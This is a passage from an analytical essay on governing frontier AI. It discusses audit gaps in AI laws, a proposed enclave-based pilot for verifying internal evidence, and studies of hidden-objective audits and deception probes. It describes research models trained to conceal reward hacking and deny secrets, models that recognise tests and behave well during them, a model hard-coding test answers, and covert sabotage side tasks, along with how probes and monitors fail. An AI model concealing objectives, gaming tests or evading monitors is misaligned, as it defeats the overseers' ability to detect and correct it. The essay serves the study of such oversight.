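These arguments treat explanation as a means of correcting mistakes, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people are owed explanations even when a decision was right. AI gives the people who control it power over others, and they sometimes use that power to govern, which for Lazar means setting and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Good aims alone do not justify such power. Those who hold it must follow public rules and be open to challenge, which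 he calls procedural legitimacy. They must also have the right to exercise it, which he calls proper authority and which even a wise and kind dictator lacks.

Lazar adds that people must be able to tell whether these conditions hold. He imagines a town that selects 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town chose her, but she cannot show it, so Lazar concludes that the attempt to give her authority has failed. Explanations are therefore owed mainly to the whole political community that authorises the power, but also to the people affected by particular decisions.

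### How much evidence is enough

Even a complete and honest report doesn't settle what threshold the regulator should set. Suppose the regulator can make the probe more sensitive, so that it flags 95% of deceptive models but also 30% of honest ones. Among 1,000 models, it would then pass 5 deceptive ones instead of 20, but block 270 honest ones instead of 90. The stricter setting blocks twelve more honest models for each additional deceptive model it stops. A validation study can measure that ratio, but whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on how much harm a deceptive model would do, who would suffer, and what people lose when a useful model stays off the market.

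Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that developers already make many such judgements and present them as technical. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run evaluations and request corrective measures. But in practice enforcement relies on a voluntary code, which lists the stages at which developers should disclose information and largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

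Her clearest example comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model may refuse when evaluators test whether it can do something dangerous, which leaves them unsure whether it could have done it. She says OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which makes it less likely to miss a dangerous ability but may overstate what the model can do. She considers this defensible and partly disclosed, but objects that OpenAI does not identify it in the card as a choice about which error to prefer.

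Her second example comes from the same card, which reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment and saying it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Her third example is Anthropic, which withheld one model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release and days later committed to hosting outside evaluators.

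The second example supports the argument best, because better measurements of the lost reliability would not determine how much loss is acceptable. The first is weaker because more testing could settle part of it. A developer could, for instance, measure a version of the model trained not to refuse. The third is also weaker, because it is a corporate decision about access rather than a judgement hidden inside a test.

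Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which such judgements arise. For a deception probe, the list might include what counts as deception, where to set the threshold and when to stop looking, but it would not prescribe the answers. Developers would place each decision on the list and state the principles behind it. The Office could then compare companies and challenge outliers.

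Lazar also argues that such choices should be on record because people who exercise power in a community's name implicate it in their values, and the community needs to know those values to be able to object. His example of a hidden rule comes from Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to Australians it classed as overpaid in benefits. A class action revealed that the system estimated income by averaging, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

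### From decisions about people to hidden objectives

The point about selective reporting also applies to frontier models, because developers have commercial reasons to release them and outsiders usually see only what developers choose to show. The point about thresholds applies too, and matters more because a mistake with a frontier model could affect far more people than one refused loan.

The argument from standing needs adjusting, because a rejected borrower knows that a bank has made a decision about her, but nobody is told that a model has a hidden objective. Courts that waited for an injured person with grounds for suspicion would act only after the harm. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do allow a demand for explanation without visible errors, when someone who makes highly consequential decisions has the ability or the incentive to benefit personally at society's expense. They mention company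 boards, which may have to explain decisions publicly and in advance. The duty to the political community that Lazar describes fits even better, because it requires no individual victim. It is less clear that releasing a model counts as governing in his sense, although he does count a model's decisions about which requests to refuse as governing.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other accountability tools, and the comparison helps to show why people turn to interpretability for hidden objectives.

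| Accountability tool | Where it works well | Difficulty with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | Problems that people can state fully in formal terms, such as encryption | Nobody has a formal definition that covers every harmful objective |
| Statistical evidence | Outcomes that people can measure, where they can afford to wait for some failures, such as loan approvals by sex | The model may behave well until a rare and costly occasion |
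| Explanation | Problems that are hard to specify in advance and where inputs may be wrong | Someone first needs a tool that can find the objective |

The explanations they have in mind are much easier to produce than those needed to find a hidden objective. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can change the applicant's race in the data and see whether the decision changes. She does not have to look inside the model, so the bank can keep its trade secrets. This works because she knows which factor to test and its influence shows in the output. Someone looking for a hidden objective may not know what the objective is, and the model may behave identically with and without it in every test.

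Huang and Hooker's remedy has the same limit. They recommend that companies check a model's actual outputs for defined groups of customers instead of relying on a plot. An insurer has thousands of such outputs to examine, but a model that is waiting for an opportunity has not yet shown the behavior that investigators want to detect.

Lazar thinks the use of a complex model can be legitimate without a detailed account of how it works. It is often enough to explain which rules and data a system uses and who was responsible for it. That is plausible for welfare payments. But a developer could follow public rules, hold proper authority, document every choice and still release a deceptive model because nobody could detect the deception. Legitimacy concerns who may take a risk on other people's behalf and how, so establishing it does not show how large the risk is.

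Lazar's answer to another objection helps the governance side more. Critics say accuracy matters more than explanation, since a patient would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to test whether treatments work, doctors whom patients have good reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share. When these are missing, people have more reason to care about how a decision was made. Tests for hidden objectives have few known answers to check against, and developers' interests do not always match the public's, so Lazar's reasoning implies that procedure matters more for frontier models than for medicine.

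### Who argues this for mechanistic tools

None of these writers argues specifically that governance should come before validation for mechanistic tools, which study a network's internal workings and include sparse autoencoders and activation patching. Other writers may hold this position. Dhar and colleagues suggest probes for auditors and compliance officers, and sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing for developers, but they do not say whether institutions or validation should come first.

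Two informal pieces come closer to arguing for governance first. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, identifies as a political obstacle that most mechanistic interpretability research will make models more capable instead of improving oversight. In a newsletter piece, *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller writes that claiming to see inside a model means claiming an authority reserved for people with access. Both pieces are about who benefits from the tools, and neither gives a reason to delay validating them.

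*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* comes closest to a worked-out version of the governance-first approach. It sets eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. Experts in medicine, law or finance first define the safety properties that matter, and technical auditors then locate and validate the relevant circuits, so the needs of governance determine what validation has to show. However, setting the requirements first has not removed the technical obstacle. Current methods fail two critical requirements: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully into the experts' terms while measuring how much the translation covers.

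Other work on these tools instead treats governance as dependent on technical methods. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) presents interpretability as infrastructure for governance, and argues that audits, certification and insurance rely on technical methods that can produce verifiable causal evidence. Sharkey and colleagues observe that governance efforts rarely specify how they would use an understanding of a model's internals. They attribute uncertainty about its value for governance largely to unsolved technical problems.

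### Is procedure around an invalid tool theatre?

Procedure cannot make an uninformative probe informative, and it may make a meaningless result look official. For example, insurance regulators' guidance asked for plots, but Xin and colleagues then showed that such plots could make a biased model look neutral, so the plots could not establish that a model was unbiased.

Advocates of governance first reply that an institution does not have to accept a tool as the developer presents it. It can refuse to count a probe result until the developer reports how often the probe catches deception in cases with known answers. It can also require the developer to limit the claim to what the probe showed on the conversations tested. If the developer can do neither, the institution can disregard the result and decide on other grounds.

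Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe what such a demand could look like for decisions about people. They treat the explanation method as a system separate from the AI, with its own predictions. If it attributes a refused loan to low income, it also implies what the AI would decide at a slightly higher income, and an examiner can test that prediction. Repeating the test over many cases shows how often the explanation matches the AI and in which cases it fails. A regulator could then require a match in a set proportion of cases or in particular kinds of case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also note that courts have ways to deal with missing records, such as drawing an inference against the party that could have supplied them. A similar rule for frontier models would give developers a reason to keep their probe logs.

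This reply also gives a reason to think that institutions come first, not only that they are necessary. A regulator can order a validation study, but a company has no obligation to publish the results or delay a release just because a study was done. This is a good reason to set up the regulator early, but it does not show that trust depends more on the regulator than on the tool, because ordering a study is useless if the study cannot be done.

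The reply also depends on a regulator that can tell a good validation study from a bad one. Martino Lena's list would help the AI Office find judgements worth questioning, but the Office would still need people able to question them. Huang and Hooker similarly advise company boards to find staff or advisers who know what the tools cannot show. Without such people, a regulator could collect a complete, well-organised file of weak evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes governance as a layer of assurance, not a score for a model's behaviour. Versioned records and open test protocols make a safety claim easier to inspect, but the claim may still be false.

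A regulator also cannot produce known answers by requiring them. The shortage of clear examples of strategic deception that Smith and colleagues described would affect a regulator's test as much as a developer's. If no developer could supply the evidence, narrowing the claims would make every system card accurate, but the regulator would still not know whether a model had a hidden objective when deciding whether to allow its release.

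## The case for building both at once

Some researchers think governance and validation have to develop together because neither can start if each waits for the other. Researchers can't validate a deception probe on a leading commercial model without the model's activations, which the developer has no duty to share unless a contract or law requires it. But a regulator needs to know what the probe can show on such models to write a sensible law, and outsiders can't measure that without access.

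The deadlock is weaker for smaller models because anyone can download an open model and test a probe on it, as researchers studying circuits and sparse autoencoders have done. But results from these models may not carry over to models many times larger.

Seth and Sankarapu make this argument in their May 2026 paper on behavioural assurance, the practice of judging a model's safety from its outputs. They think interpretability is necessary for verifying the most serious safety claims but not yet sufficient, so they propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would start using it under fixed rules.

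### Fragile assurance

A safety claim is fragile, in Seth and Sankarapu's sense, if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. If a company reports a clean probe result but shares neither the probe nor the activations, nobody else can repeat the test. Wider access would fix that problem. Another company might publish every transcript of its safety tests and conclude that its model has no hidden objective. Anyone can read the transcripts, but they do not support the conclusion, so the claim needs a different kind of evidence.

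Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for many purposes. Such tests can show that a model has a capability, or establish upper limits on its bias or errors on specified inputs, because these are all facts about outputs. But they consider the same tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or is not deceptive, because a model that hides such a property can pass them.

Behavioural tests can support a claim that a model has no hidden objective, but not if the model can recognise tests and behave well during them. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in one of every 10,000 conversations, whether or not anyone is testing it. Testers who run 5,000 conversations have a 39% chance of catching it, and with 50,000 the chance is above 99%. If the model instead recognises every test and behaves well throughout, the chance is zero however many conversations they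 run. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use.

Critics of this view cite aviation and medical devices, where regulators rely on tests and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions these products meet. They see no comparable limits for frontier AI yet.

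### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu rank the access levels described earlier to compare what laws require with what outsiders can check. They place documents just above outputs and add a top level for access that a state can obtain by law. For each law or guideline, *A* is the level of access it assumes and *V* is the level that independent verifiers can get. The audit gap is the interval from *V* to *A*. The scale only ranks the levels, so we can't use it to say that one gap is twice as large as another.

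They set *V* at what the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements. These evaluation organisations get most of their evidence from model outputs.

Seth and Sankarapu then rated 21 instruments (laws, guidelines, voluntary codes and international recommendations). Green means outsiders can already verify the claims. Amber means they could if developers gave them structured access, which covers more than outputs but is subject to contracts and security limits. Red means they would need access that no independent verifier has at scale. Seven of the instruments serve as the main cases.

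| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| California's SB-53 | Outputs and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify and its governance framework | Outputs | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Outputs and documents | Amber |
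| Council of Europe AI Convention | Outputs | Amber |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Outputs | Amber |

Singapore does best because it mostly asks for claims that tests can support. Companies fill in a questionnaire and run a toolkit that measures properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. Singapore's rating is half green, for those measurements, and half amber, for hidden objectives and deception, which the toolkit does not measure. SB-53 requires frontier developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days, but it does not require an outside audit before launch. Of the other instruments in the full list besides Singapore's, 16 are amber, three are red, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

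The ratings rest partly on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. Choosing *V* is a normative decision about what a verifier ought to be able to obtain in ordinary practice. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and used secondary sources and official summaries for the others. When they moved five contested amber ratings to green for the claims that ordinary tests can settle, 17 of the 21 still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

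The ratings also don't match the definition of *A*. Seth and Sankarapu define *A* as the access that an instrument's accepted evidence assumes. For the OECD Recommendation, that is access to outputs, which outside evaluators already have, so the gap should be zero and the rating green. Its amber rating makes sense only if *A* is the access someone would need to verify the underlying safety claim. They reason this way about SB-53, which they rate red because outputs and documents cannot establish the absence of catastrophic risks, even though the law requires only outputs and documents.

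On this reading, the size of the gap depends on what we take a law to imply. A law that requires a company to document its risk management may not imply that the company's model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these instruments deliberately check procedures because nobody can verify the outcome, and that this design partly explains the gap. They object only where a law's wording implies more than its procedures can show. One of their examples is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that human overseers can "correctly interpret" a system's output but does not specify how faithful an explanation must be. Under a permissive reading, a company could comply by providing saliency maps.

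Seth and Sankarapu doubt that the gap will close by itself. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and output tests are easier to run than internal ones. Once one law accepts output tests as proof, later laws are likely to do the same. Seth and Sankarapu call this combination of pressures an incentive gradient, but they don't claim to have shown that it causes the gap to persist. Some of their evidence is thin. For example, they cite the UK renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the new name is little indication of what the staff can verify.

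### The six-part pilot

The pilot would test whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence for one specific claim. For example, a company might say that its 30-billion-parameter model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

The company would first have to state its claim in the form "the model reliably does X in context C". A general assurance that the model is safe would not qualify, because an outsider must be able to decide whether the model did X in each test case. Here X is refusing, and C might be single questions in English. The verifier would control a set of test prompts that the company has not used.

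Besides ordinary refusal rates, the company would supply three lines of evidence:

- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt is one that the claim covers;
- an activation-patching result that identifies components whose removal pushes the refusal rate below a set level;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training and not during the earlier training on general text.

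Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body sets a minimum for each line. The company and the verifier can agree on stricter thresholds but not looser ones. Otherwise, a company could negotiate a threshold it already knew its model would pass. The invented results below would clear all three minimums.

| Evidence | Minimum | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | AUROC of at least 0.95 on new cases involving concealment | 0.97 |
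| Patching | Effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate | Refusals fall from 96% to 76%, about 5 standard deviations |
| Before and after safety training | A difference greater than zero | The probe's AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.97 |

The verifier then reproduces the results by running the company's published code in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system that hides its data from outsiders and can prove which code it ran. The verifier logs any departure from the published code. The model's weights and training data stay in the enclave, so the company does not have to hand them over.

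Both sides agree on a computing budget in advance, such as the equivalent of one day on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. This stops the company from making the evaluation require ever more computing power, and the verifier from trying one analysis after another until something fails. But the budget could cut short a legitimate search, such as one for backup components that also cause refusals.

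Finally, the verifier publishes a report even if the results were reproduced only partly or not at all. The report gives the evidence, the thresholds, the record of the attempt and a verdict. This rule addresses selective reporting once an evaluation has begun, but a company could still rehearse the evaluation in private and volunteer only the models it expected to pass. Publication also creates a security risk. If a report lists the components that cause refusals, an attacker with access to the weights knows what to disable. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this danger but leave the solution open.

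### Limits by model size

Seth and Sankarapu think secure enclaves can already handle probes and small-scale patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which would include the model in the example. Full patching on frontier models with 405 billion parameters or more is still only a goal, because running them in an enclave would cost too much.

The comparison before and after training also can't be guaranteed where it needs the base model, the version before safety training, because developers may not want to expose that version for competitive reasons. A pilot on the 30-billion-parameter model might therefore produce only two of the three lines of evidence. It would be easier to start with models whose developers publish both versions, but outsiders can already study those without a new institution.

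So the pilot can't yet resolve the deadlock for frontier models, where researchers most need an institution's help to get access, but it could give evaluators and companies practice with the procedure. Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a company reporting under Article 55 could include a certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit, with the probe's AUROC and the size of the patching effect.

### What a pass would show

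All three lines of evidence could agree and still be misleading. If safety training taught the model to refuse every prompt that names a dangerous pathogen and no others, the probe would detect the names, patching would find the components that respond to them, and the comparison would correctly show that the rule emerged in safety training. But a user who described a pathogen without naming it would get an answer. The verifier would discover this only if the test prompts included such descriptions, and then the ordinary refusal rate would also reveal it.

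Combining lines of evidence helps more when their errors are more independent. If each of three lines of evidence wrongly supports a bad claim 20% of the time and the errors are independent, all three do so only 0.8% of the time. If the errors share a cause, all three could do so up to 20% of the time. In the pilot, the company supplies the code for all three lines and may have used the same prompts to develop them, so some shared errors seem likely.

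The minimum thresholds also have problems. Seth and Sankarapu based the 0.95 AUROC minimum on a study of probes for strategic deception, which reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. That study gives no reason to think 0.95 is the right level for refusals. A probe could clear it by recognising that a prompt is about weapons, which is easy to tell from the text but is weak evidence of whether the model will refuse. A probe can also have a high AUROC and a low detection rate, as the AgentDecept probe did, and that probe would clear this minimum.

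Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the patching minimum of 1.5 standard deviations and do not specify how to calculate the standard deviation. Suppose the model refuses 96% of prompts. If the verifier measures refusal rates in batches of 25 prompts, random variation gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the components pass if removing them cuts refusals by 6 points. With batches of 400, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and a cut of 1.5 points is enough. A company could then pass by identifying components that barely affect refusals. The requirement that the difference before and after training be greater than zero is weaker still. If training changed nothing, random error would make the measured difference positive about half the time.

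These thresholds could be fixed by specifying the batch size and requiring a minimum difference. A reproducible result that gives the wrong explanation is harder to deal with. Méloux and colleagues found that changing the settings of a circuit search could produce an almost entirely different circuit. A verifier who used the company's code and settings would find the same circuit the company did, and would not learn that other settings can produce a different one.

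Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive and that agreement among several is better than relying on one. They also want pilots to try to fool the tests and to report uncertainty, so that nobody treats a reproduced probe result as proof of the property it tests for. If the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible enough, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to support. To people who think interpretability is too immature for regulation, they answer that this is why the pilot is voluntary.

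These replies are reasonable for an experiment, but the pilot still doesn't match the problem. Seth and Sankarapu argue that output tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives. Yet the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide case by case, which excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Their example is refusal, which output tests can measure directly. A company could submit a narrower claim, such as that the model answers honestly in a given set of scenarios, but that would leave open how it behaves in others. The pilot would usefully test whether companies and verifiers can work together on internal evidence, but it would not yet test the claims that make such evidence necessary.

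Some researchers would use AI control to avoid the need for such claims. They would design deployment rules so that even a misaligned model can do only limited harm. Seth and Sankarapu regard control as a complement to such claims. Control limits risk only while the deployment rules hold, and some laws require information about the model itself.

### Earlier proposals to join the two

Seth and Sankarapu had already made two related proposals in 2025. *Interpretability as Alignment*, which they wrote with Aadit Sengupta, asks developers to design models for inspection from the start. Permanent logs would link a model's outputs to particular circuits, so that an auditor could trace a decision. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on each new version to check that a circuit worked as before. Insurers could set prices partly by how robust the safety-critical circuits were, and buyers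 could write such requirements into contracts.

This goes further than the 2026 pilot, which would examine models as they are. The design requirements might also make models less capable, and the paper reports no experiment that measures any such loss. It warns of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny, and notes that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. If so, a log that lists one circuit for each decision could seem more precise to auditors than it is.

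Seth and Sankarapu (2025) also propose standard measures of the quality of explanations in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*. They argue that auditors currently have to accept almost any explanation because there is no agreed way to score one. The measures would cover qualities such as faithfulness, stability and simplicity, with additional ones for sectors such as healthcare and finance. They warn that companies can raise a score by adjusting settings, such as the reference input against which a method compares the real one, so they want measures that resist this. Critics doubt that one set of measures can suit both a hospital and a bank, and some would give more weight to expert judgement. Seth and Sankarapu suggest a common core that experts would supplement.

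Standard measures would make it harder for a company to choose the test that makes its tool look best. But widely used measures can still be inaccurate, as the weak standard tests for sparse autoencoders showed. *TRACE* (2026), a later proposal for scoring how well organisations govern explanations, leaves open whether an organisation could improve its score without improving its governance.

All three of Seth and Sankarapu's papers come from one company with a commercial interest in the subject. *Hi, I'm Pratinav Seth!*, Seth's own page, lists him as a research scientist at Lexsi Labs, which was called AryaXAI Alignment Labs until 2025. SiliconIndia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* names Sankarapu as chief executive of Arya.ai and promotes its AryaXAI product as simplifying compliance and audits. A rule that required internal evidence could increase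 demand for such products. The pilot uses general methods that anyone can apply, and readers can check its reasoning. However, the 2025 papers should not count as independent support for the 2026 one.

Sharkey and colleagues offer a more independent comparison, although many of them worked for AI developers or safety organisations. The policy section of their 2025 review suggests several ways better tools could help governments. Evaluators could check whether a model was deliberately underperforming on a test. Investigators could study an incident using saved records of the model's inputs and internal states, which would be much more complete than the records of a nuclear accident. More speculatively, inspectors could verify that a company was following the law or that a state was following a treaty.

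Sharkey and colleagues caution that interpretability had so far produced few tools that made leading systems safer in practice, and they want researchers to compare it with other methods before anyone relies on it for safety. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false and cite it as an example of a policy argument that went beyond the evidence.

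### What would change their minds

Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if any of three findings held over the next two or three years. The first is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. The second is that, in pilots, their three lines of evidence are no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. The third is that oversight bodies routinely accept procedural evidence as sufficient for the catastrophic-risk claims in red-rated laws. Any one of these would suggest that the audit gap is temporary, and two would suggest that their proposals are misdirected.

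The finding about oversight bodies is a poor test, because a regulator can accept evidence that does not support the claim. Seth and Sankarapu themselves distinguish between satisfying a law and verifying what the law covers. The comparison with behavioural tests is the most informative of the three, but a pilot on refusals could not provide it. Researchers would need models whose hidden objectives they already knew, so that they could see which method found more of those objectives.

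## What tests with known answers have shown

Researchers already build such models, give each one to investigators who don't know what is hidden in it, and count how often the investigators find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

These tests help show whether anyone can validate interpretability tools well enough today to support the most important claims. So far they show that tools that examine a model's internals sometimes help with a search, and that the newest probes can detect some lies that nobody could detect from the model's output. They do not show how often any tool would find an objective that arose in ordinary training.

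### The hidden-objectives game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

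Seth and Sankarapu count the game as a success for interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to data. But the more successful teams had both the tools and the data. An investigator who can search a model's training data may find the text that taught it the objective without using a probe or autoencoder. To measure what the tools contributed, we would have to compare teams that had the same data and different tools. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain why one of them failed.

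The game also introduced a technique that uses no access to the model's internals. Investigators get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to keep a secret may mostly affect what it writes as the assistant, so the model may reveal the secret when it writes as the user.

The game therefore shows that people can find a planted objective, but not how much interpretability helped. It also had no harmless decoy models, so it could not show how often investigators would wrongly flag a harmless model.

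### Internal tools against output-only methods

Later tests compared the two kinds of method directly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model answered every question as if the user were a woman, but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess each secret.

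When the auditor asked directly, prefilling worked best. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the coded instruction. On those two secrets, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, did better than the transcript alone but worse than prefilling. No method worked well on the secret word at first.

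Cywiński and colleagues suggest that internal tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations the tools read. An internal tool can therefore miss information that the model has but isn't using at that moment.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

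With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three worked on outputs, using a second model to write many varied prompts. The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, across five internal tools.

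| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Trained on examples of not confessing | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | About 0 | −3.8 |

A developer could truthfully report that internal tools improve audits, or that they make audits worse, depending on which models it used for the test.

Tools could also hurt results by distracting the investigator. One tool pushed the model's activations in an "honest" direction, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have. In other cases, the investigator missed a good clue from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming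 contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better.

There were also clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with prefilling and varied prompts instead, so the autoencoder was helpful but not necessary.

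Activation oracles, a newer kind of internal tool, are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that they match or exceed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. They were also among the stronger internal tools in the 56-model comparison, where they beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among their problems, along with a flaw in how researchers test them. An oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, telling an auditor nothing she couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

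### How accurate are deception probes?

A probe's task is easier than an investigator's because it only scores a response for one property. In the 2025 study behind the pilot's 0.95 minimum, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes in realistic scenarios where a model concealed something. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, as Seth and Sankarapu report.

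Later tests suggest that such probes partly detect things other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most older probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the character prompt, the AUROC of one of the 2025 probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than chance.

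In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Nearly all the older probes tended to score the true answer as the lie, apparently because it disobeyed an instruction. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Brackets test |
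|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| 2025 study, trained on role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Yes/no contrast, the recipe behind the sleeper-agent probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a flat-earther as lying if its answer contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false information either way. Some people would not call this lying, and they can dismiss the character test but not the brackets test, which involves no character. The new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is weaker evidence than it seems, because its training data included cases where obeying an instruction meant giving a false answer. The results show that the earlier probes respond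 to obedience and to prompts as well as to falsehood. They do not overturn the figures for the 2025 scenarios, which the researchers did not repeat.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style, though training on as few as four styles let them cope with new ones. Some probes detected that the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model deceived. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes made for those.

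More varied training data may be another solution. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect statements that the model believes to be false, but not an intention to deceive. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads many layers and words at once, so it is much more complex than a linear probe.

One test used AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to do a harmful side task along with their normal work. On one set of tasks, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agents' actions. The monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, which often reveals a plan, so this result does not show that probes beat every output-only method. The probe's more practical advantage may be cost, since the monitors were orders of magnitude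 more expensive to run.

Their other main test comes closest to testing the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Two models each denied having the same hidden goal, and one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts didn't show which one. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials. This is progress, because Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting earlier in 2026. But each denial concerned a particular goal, so an investigator would first have to think of the right goal to ask about.

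### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, even though the probe performs as well as the 2025 study reported. With the 94% and 3% rates from the hidden-goal test, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

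Such a probe would still be very useful for choosing which responses to read. Reviewers could read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000 and see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second check had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, applying it to those 1,094 would leave about 90 deceptive responses and 10 honest ones. In practice the two checks might share some mistakes, but a careful human review could still remove many false alarms.

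The same probe would be a poor basis for automatically blocking a response or accusing a model of deception because of one flag. It also could not show that the model never deceives, because it failed to flag five deceptive responses.

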